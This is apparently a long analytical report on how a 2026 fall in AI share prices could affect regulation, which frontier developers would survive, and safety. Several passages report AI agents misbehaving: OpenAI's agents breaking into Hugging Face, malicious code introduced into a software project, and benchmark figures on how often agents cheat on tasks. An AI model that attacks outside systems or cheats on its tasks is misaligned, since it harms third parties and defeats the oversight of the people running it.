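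But such conditions usually end when the company repays the money. In 2009 several large American banks hurried to repay their rescue funds, partly to escape limits on executives' pay. The conditions would also apply only to the weakest developers, because the richest would never need a rescue. Congress could solve both problems by using the rescue as an occasion to pass a law imposing the same duties on every frontier developer. But unless those duties have been drafted in advance, officials negotiating a rescue over a weekend are likely to settle for whatever financial terms they used last time.

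### Proposals made at record prices

Congress was already under pressure to regulate AI before prices fell. By September 14, 2026, members had introduced dozens of bills to restrict or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development*). The next day, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until the House had passed safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Even technology executives were asking for rules (ABC News, 2026, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*).

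Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that same month. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The year's most sweeping proposal came about a month before the market's peak, when AI companies were as rich as they had ever been.

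It has not become law. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found legislators more willing to regulate but expected no quick result. High share prices did not stop people from proposing strict rules. They may have helped stop Congress from passing those rules, but Republican control of both houses and a president who disliked regulation may have helped too.

### The midterm elections

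On November 3, Democrats won control of Congress and several governorships. The winners included Gina Hinojosa in Texas, one of the Democrats who had promised to slow AI development, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). NPR described the result as partly a revolt against data centers, which many voters feared would use too much water and energy.

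Two days later the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. Investors feared that new Democratic governors would pause data-center construction, according to Gioino's *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026). UBS analysts estimated that pauses could threaten around 30% of the American capacity expected to open in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

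Ellen expects falling prices to lead to regulation, but in this case the fear of regulation came first and drove prices down. Other news that day was good, as unemployment claims and interest rates on government debt had both fallen, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The losses also fit a fear of construction delays. AMD, which sells chips for new data centers, lost 17%, while Amazon and Alphabet, which already own many data centers, lost about 2%. Before that day's fall, the Nasdaq was only about 7% below its record, which is too little to explain a landslide.

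Limits on data centers could reduce catastrophic risk by slowing the growth of compute, although voters wanted them for other reasons. But they are a crude tool, because a pause treats a site that trains frontier models the same as one that stores photographs, leaves existing sites running and may send new ones abroad. If the UBS estimate is right, much of the effect would not come until 2028.

### Lawsuits and White House deadlines

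| Event | Date in 2026 | AI share prices | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act introduced | September | Near their record | Loss of control |
| White House accord with AI companies | September 29 | Near their record | Safety |
| Eight states sue OpenAI | October 14 | Starting to fall | Harm to users, especially children |
| Midterm elections | November 3 | Moderately lower | Many issues, including data centers |
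| California sues OpenAI | November 16 | Falling steeply | The July break-in at Hugging Face |
| White House announces deadlines | December 3 | Well below their record | Carrying out the September accord |

California's suit is the clearest response to an AI incident. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their models during tests, even if Congress does nothing. Eight states sued OpenAI in October in a case that, like California's, is not about investors' losses. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, which OpenAI disputes.

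The White House deadlines came after prices had fallen, but they carry out a voluntary accord that companies had signed a week before the market peaked. The fall in prices may have affected the timing of the deadlines, but it cannot have caused the accord. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31 to set up their safety teams and hire auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

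President Trump did not become friendlier to regulation as AI share prices fell. On November 19, with those shares near their autumn low, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The new Congress, which meets in January, would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Casar has said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, is a priority for that Congress.

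The year's AI incidents and local anger about data centers explain these events better than falling prices do. If investors' losses had been the main cause, the new measures would probably have dealt with supplier guarantees, hidden debts or pension funds. Ellen's claim hasn't been fully tested yet, because two months is too short for a crash to produce a law. Even at the speed of Sarbanes-Oxley, a law prompted by the fall in prices that began in October 2026 would not pass until about June 2027.

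## Which AI developers would survive a funding squeeze, and what that means for safety

A funding squeeze could change the AI industry before Congress does, because some developers would run out of money and others wouldn't. Which ones survive matters for safety, since developers differ in who controls them, how they test their models and how much they publish.

### Which developers have money of their own

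| Developer | Cash from other businesses | If new funding stopped | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Search, advertising, cloud computing | Slower construction | Largely Alphabet's two founders |
| Meta | Advertising | Slower construction | Mark Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI | Rockets, satellite internet | AI would compete with rockets for cash | Elon Musk |
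| OpenAI | None | Heavy losses would drain its reserves | A nonprofit foundation |
| Anthropic | None | Large reserves would cover small losses | Its founders and a trust |
| Chinese developers | Alibaba has online shopping, startups have little | Alibaba could continue, some startups could not | Various owners, under the Chinese state |

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of the cash its businesses brought in, so it already relies on investors for part of that spending. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. Without outside money, Alphabet would have had to cut its capital spending that quarter by only about 17%. Its purchase commitments would make a quick cut awkward but wouldn't threaten its survival. Meta could also keep operating on its advertising profits if it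 built less.

SpaceX is less financially secure than its rocket and satellite businesses make it seem. The research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic, Amended* that SpaceX received about $5 billion, or 34.5% of its revenue, from a single customer in the third quarter. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, which rents chips from SpaceX and competes with its AI models. If Anthropic had to cut that spending, SpaceX could lose about a third of its revenue.

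OpenAI is the most exposed of the large American developers. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, according to documents described in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a larger Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion. In February, OpenAI forecast that it would use $25 billion of cash in 2026, after using $8 billion in 2025 (金融界, *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？*, 2026). By December, it was on course to use $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026).

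OpenAI was also finding it harder to raise money. Deutscher (2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*) described a successful share sale in early November. According to Pritchard (2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*), a month later OpenAI had extended a $20 billion round at the same valuation because it had not raised the full amount.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Spread over 2027 to 2030, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times OpenAI's annualized revenue. OpenAI is a private company and doesn't have to publish its contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much of this spending it could cancel.

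Anthropic has promised even more but has lost far less. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, which it attributed to short-term computing and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, it made a profit equal to 15% of revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion.

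### Which obligations Anthropic can cancel

Anthropic had to describe its contracts when it went public. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it on computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports another $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total. In the table below, the terms for the three large cloud companies come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the rest come from Cape Fear Advisors. The last row may overlap with others.

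| Supplier | Amount | How Anthropic can get out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | It must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by June 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver capacity |
| SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | 90 days' notice, starting in January and March 2027 |
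| Conditional or terminable arrangements | $213.8 billion | If a condition fails, or by using a right to cancel |

Anthropic has committed to buy $121.3 billion of computing from Google by 2033 and must pay the full amount even if it uses less. Its own customers have made few such commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of services left to deliver under signed contracts, and it has promised its suppliers more than 80 times that amount.

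Most of the conditional spending depends on events at other companies. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda lapses if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building. In October Musk claimed that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depended on AI data centers. If that were true, a squeeze would free Anthropic from some bills but also take away computing it was counting on.

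The SpaceX contracts cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery, slightly more than the average minimum payments to the three cloud companies combined. They are also the easiest to end, so Anthropic can cut this cost quickly. But SpaceX, a competitor, can also give notice and cut Anthropic's supply just as quickly. In May Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

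Anthropic also has some flexibility in the data centers it is planning for itself. It secures the buildings early and waits to commit to chips until it is surer how many it needs, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical site, so waiting keeps much of the spending optional. Anthropic has also postponed part of its chip rent by borrowing through notes worth $42 billion. The 9% interest compounds instead of being paid in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). After five years, $10 billion of postponed rent would become a debt of $15.4 billion.

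### How long the cash would last

Suppose Anthropic can raise no more money and its revenue suddenly falls to half its third-quarter level. It would start with the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. That figure excludes a $14.8 billion credit line, which might be hard to use in a crisis, and the proceeds of the November share sale, which make Anthropic safer than this example suggests.

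Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion under its commitments over the following twelve months, or $5.8 billion a month. Its other costs in the third quarter, excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, were about 27 cents per dollar of revenue, or $1.5 billion a month. The example assumes those other costs stay the same and Anthropic buys no computing beyond what it has already committed to.

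| Per month | Commitments kept | Conditional ones cut | All commitments halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | $5.8 billion | $5.5 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Other costs | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Revenue | $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Shortfall | $4.5 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Months until the cash runs out | 29 | 31 | 82 |

Dropping every conditional commitment would keep Anthropic going only two months longer, because just $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due in the first year. To last much longer, Anthropic would need its suppliers to accept less than the contracts require. They might agree, since partial payment is better for them than a bankrupt customer, especially if nobody else wants the chips.

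The bills will probably grow. If the remaining $826 billion fell due evenly over ten years and revenue halved, the cash would last about 26 months instead of 29. If revenue only stopped growing, the cash would last more than four years even with those larger bills. A funding squeeze is therefore unlikely to put Anthropic out of business soon unless it also loses a large share of its customers.

OpenAI has less room. According to *OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？* (慢富生活, 2026), an AI-written article based on press reports, it had more than $100 billion of cash at the end of September. That would last two and a half years if OpenAI used $40 billion a year. But the article puts OpenAI's expected revenue for 2027 at $105 billion, twice its annualized revenue in November. If revenue stayed at $50 billion while OpenAI spent as planned, it would use $95 billion in a year and run out in about 13 months.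 To make the cash last two years, it would have to cut planned spending by almost a third. These are rough figures from a weak source, but OpenAI's survival clearly depends on growth that had stalled by the end of November.

### Who could take over a failing developer

Another company would probably buy a failing developer before it closed, because its models, researchers and customers would still be valuable. OpenAI is too expensive for almost anyone at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. If it lost 80% of that value, it would cost $250 billion, and Microsoft, already a large shareholder, could probably raise that much. Competition authorities might object to a sale, though they would have to weigh their concerns against the risk that the developer would otherwise go bankrupt.

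Anthropic's ownership structure makes an unwelcome takeover very difficult. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three groups with power over the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Ordinary shareholders split the remaining votes. Anthropic's large business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

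A rival therefore could not take control just by buying cheap shares after a crash. But the structure protects the founders' power more reliably than safety. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust seems capable of good corporate governance but isn't really a safety body. If Anthropic were close to failing, employees with much of their wealth in its shares would have good reason to side with whoever offered a rescue.

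In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board could not run the company without employees, and Altman returned within days.

A buyer can also get a developer's staff and models without taking on its ownership structure. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and paid to use its models without buying the company. If Google or Amazon did the same with Anthropic, the trust would still elect a board, but the board would govern a company that had lost most of its staff.

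Suppliers could gain influence over AI developers well before a rescue. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Anthropic could then lose that money just as its sales fell short, and Google would be negotiating as its investor, supplier and competitor.

### Safety records and bank balances

Two published comparisons give some idea of what would change if only the richest developers survived. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade companies. The grades below are from the December 2025 edition. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and its figures measure how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

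| Developer | Ability to survive a squeeze | Safety Index grade | Cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Very strong | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Meta | Very strong | D range | No figure |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Fairly strong | D range | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Anthropic | Strong, if customers stay | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | Weakest of the five | C+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

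OpenAI, the developer most likely to run out of money, shares the best safety grade and has the lowest cheating rate. Meta and SpaceX, two of the three developers with other businesses, have grades in the D range. On this evidence, if OpenAI failed and Meta and SpaceX survived, the average developer would be worse at safety.

The evidence doesn't support much confidence in that ranking. The index mainly grades what companies promise and disclose, including their safety plans and how they assess risks, so a company that publishes a detailed plan can earn a better grade than one that does the same work without publishing it. The grades were also a year old by December 2026. No company, including the leaders, received better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival, which is the graded subject closest to loss of control.

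Gray Swan tests how models behave, so it is harder for a developer to get a good result just by writing a good policy document. But an agent that cheats on a task would not necessarily escape control or help design a weapon. The gap between Google's two models is also larger than the gap between its better model and any other developer's, which suggests a buyer could learn little about a developer's next model from the average of its past ones.

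The two top-graded developers also had the most alarming incidents of 2026, OpenAI with the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic with the malicious code in a real software project. These incidents show that a C+ developer is still far from safe. They don't show that the two were more careless than the others, because their agents were among the most capable and outside investigators looked at them closely.

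### Fewer racers, each with more power

The best argument for letting the weaker developers fail is that a government can watch three companies more closely than six, because inspectors with enough technical skill are scarce. An agreement to slow down is also easier to negotiate when fewer companies have to sign it. Going from six developers to three reduces the number of pairs that have to trust each other from 15 to three.

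Fewer developers could also mean fewer chances for an accident. If six developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one did would be 26%. With three developers, it would be 14%. But this assumes the survivors stay as safe as they were. If they bought the failed companies' chips and trained larger models, each could become more dangerous. If each survivor's risk rose to 10%, the combined risk would be 27%, slightly higher than with the original six.

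The survivors would also have more power over everyone else. Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX can outvote or largely outvote their ordinary shareholders. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who wrote in September, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." He was objecting to proposed regulation that he thought would favor Anthropic, but a bust could concentrate control without new rules. A government that depended on two or three companies for its cyberdefense would also find it harder to punish one of them.

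The greatest danger may come while the weaker developers are still trying to survive. In a hypothetical case, a developer with $50 billion of annual revenue expects a new model to raise it by a fifth, so a month's delay for more safety tests would cost about $830 million. That is less than 1% of the developer's cash if it has $100 billion in the bank. If it has only $5 billion, the delay would take 17% of its cash and it might fail before it could sell the model, even though the model would be just as risky.

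A cautious developer could avoid some of that pressure by cutting costs early. Anthropic spent only $2.4 billion serving its customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, against revenue of $16.3 billion. It could therefore keep its existing products running with far less computing if its suppliers released it from its contracts. But it would then have to give up much of its research on new products, and customers could soon leave for a competitor.

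### The September promises

On September 12, 2026, the heads of the leading American developers publicly supported slowing down (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei published an essay in the morning arguing that developers must pace the development of the most capable models. An hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman then agreed that "we need to pace the frontier," and in the evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction, though the details needed work.

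Meta, which was not one of the four, could finance a large training program from advertising revenue while the others held back. The others would then have good reason to stop waiting for Meta.

The promises were also vague, since the companies had not agreed on how much to slow down. No outsider could fine them for going faster. David Sacks challenged them to start without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would prove they wanted rules only to protect their own lead.

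Anthropic soon made its promise more conditional in its prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, it will accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. In an amended filing, it added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, which would trigger further safety rules. Anthropic could therefore face its most expensive safety obligations during a funding squeeze.

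A squeeze could make poorer developers more willing to join a slowdown. Developers that can't afford a larger training run give up nothing by agreeing not to attempt one, and a general agreement would stop richer competitors from pulling away. The richest developers would have the most to gain by refusing, because they could still fund larger runs and extend their lead.

Existing contracts make slowing down expensive even for developers that want to. Anthropic owes its three main cloud suppliers an average of about $34 billion a year whether or not it uses their chips. If it left a fifth of that capacity idle, it would still pay about $6.8 billion a year for the unused chips. It could give those chips to safety researchers or paying customers instead, but in a squeeze it would need revenue from them, and it might not have enough customers to use them all.

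Altman's position has already become harder to maintain. In an interview released on the day of the promises, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. That decision ruled out a large source of cash. By December, OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion privately, though it still had enough money that it did not need to go public immediately.

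Promises to slow down can also contribute to a squeeze. Olson reports that markets around the world dipped on the first Monday after the statements, as investors considered what slower AI development would do to economic growth. A developer that kept its word might see its share price fall, and if it needed to sell shares, the lower price would quickly reduce how much it could raise.

The four executives may have been sincere, but they made the promises when AI shares were near their record high and none of their companies was short of cash. A promise that depends on every rival keeping it is weakest when one of them is about to fail, because that company has the least to lose by breaking it.

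### Whether a US bust would favor China

Amodei accepted that any slowdown among democracies had a limit, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American developers slowed by more than their lead over China. A bust could cause the same problem through an unintended slowdown.

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China would gain in the long run. After a bust, American companies would raise prices and retreat to rich customers and government contracts. Chinese developers, with state support and cheap models that anyone can download, would take over the markets the Americans left, especially in developing countries. As hospitals, ministries and telephone networks built Chinese AI into their systems, switching would become more expensive. China could eventually set the standard for much of the world and gain opportunities for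 spying.

Part of this argument was out of date a year later. One premise was that language models were reaching a plateau, which their 2026 results in mathematics contradict. Another part was a prediction that American AI would become too expensive to spread widely, but both Anthropic and OpenAI were cutting prices by autumn 2026. A bust that left data centers short of tenants would push prices down further, at least until the weaker companies had left the market.

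The argument about cheap models has held up much better. Olson reports that Chinese startups made most of the best open models, and that some American companies were using them to save money. A company cutting its budget in a recession would have even more reason to switch. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models on the market.

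A funding squeeze could quickly reverse such a small lead. Suppose American developers are three months ahead, and a lack of money halves their progress for a year while Chinese developers carry on as before. The Americans would make six months of progress and the Chinese twelve, putting the Chinese three months ahead.

Chinese developers probably could not carry on as before, because they are short of chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even if SpaceX switched off half of Colossus 2, the rest would have about seven times Horinger's capacity. Catching up is also easier than leading, since a follower can study what has worked for others. DeepSeek says that Huawei chips now handle substantial traffic for one of its models, but answering questions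 takes much less computing than training the next frontier model.

A bust might ease China's chip shortage by changing American policy. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. If American orders collapsed, Nvidia would have many more chips to sell and a stronger reason to lobby for looser export rules. In early December 2026 The Information was already reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. The US government could instead tighten the rules to protect a shrinking lead, as Chatham House expects, though smugglers would still get some chips through.

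China is therefore more likely to gain customers from an American bust than to take a clear lead in the most capable models. That would still matter for safety, because the Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index also received grades in the D range, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, even if it turns out to help with cyberattacks.

Chatham House also expects American developers to turn to the military for reliable income. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic could withstand its later dispute with the government over military uses because its other revenue was growing fast. A developer with a year of cash left would find it much harder to turn down such a reliable customer.
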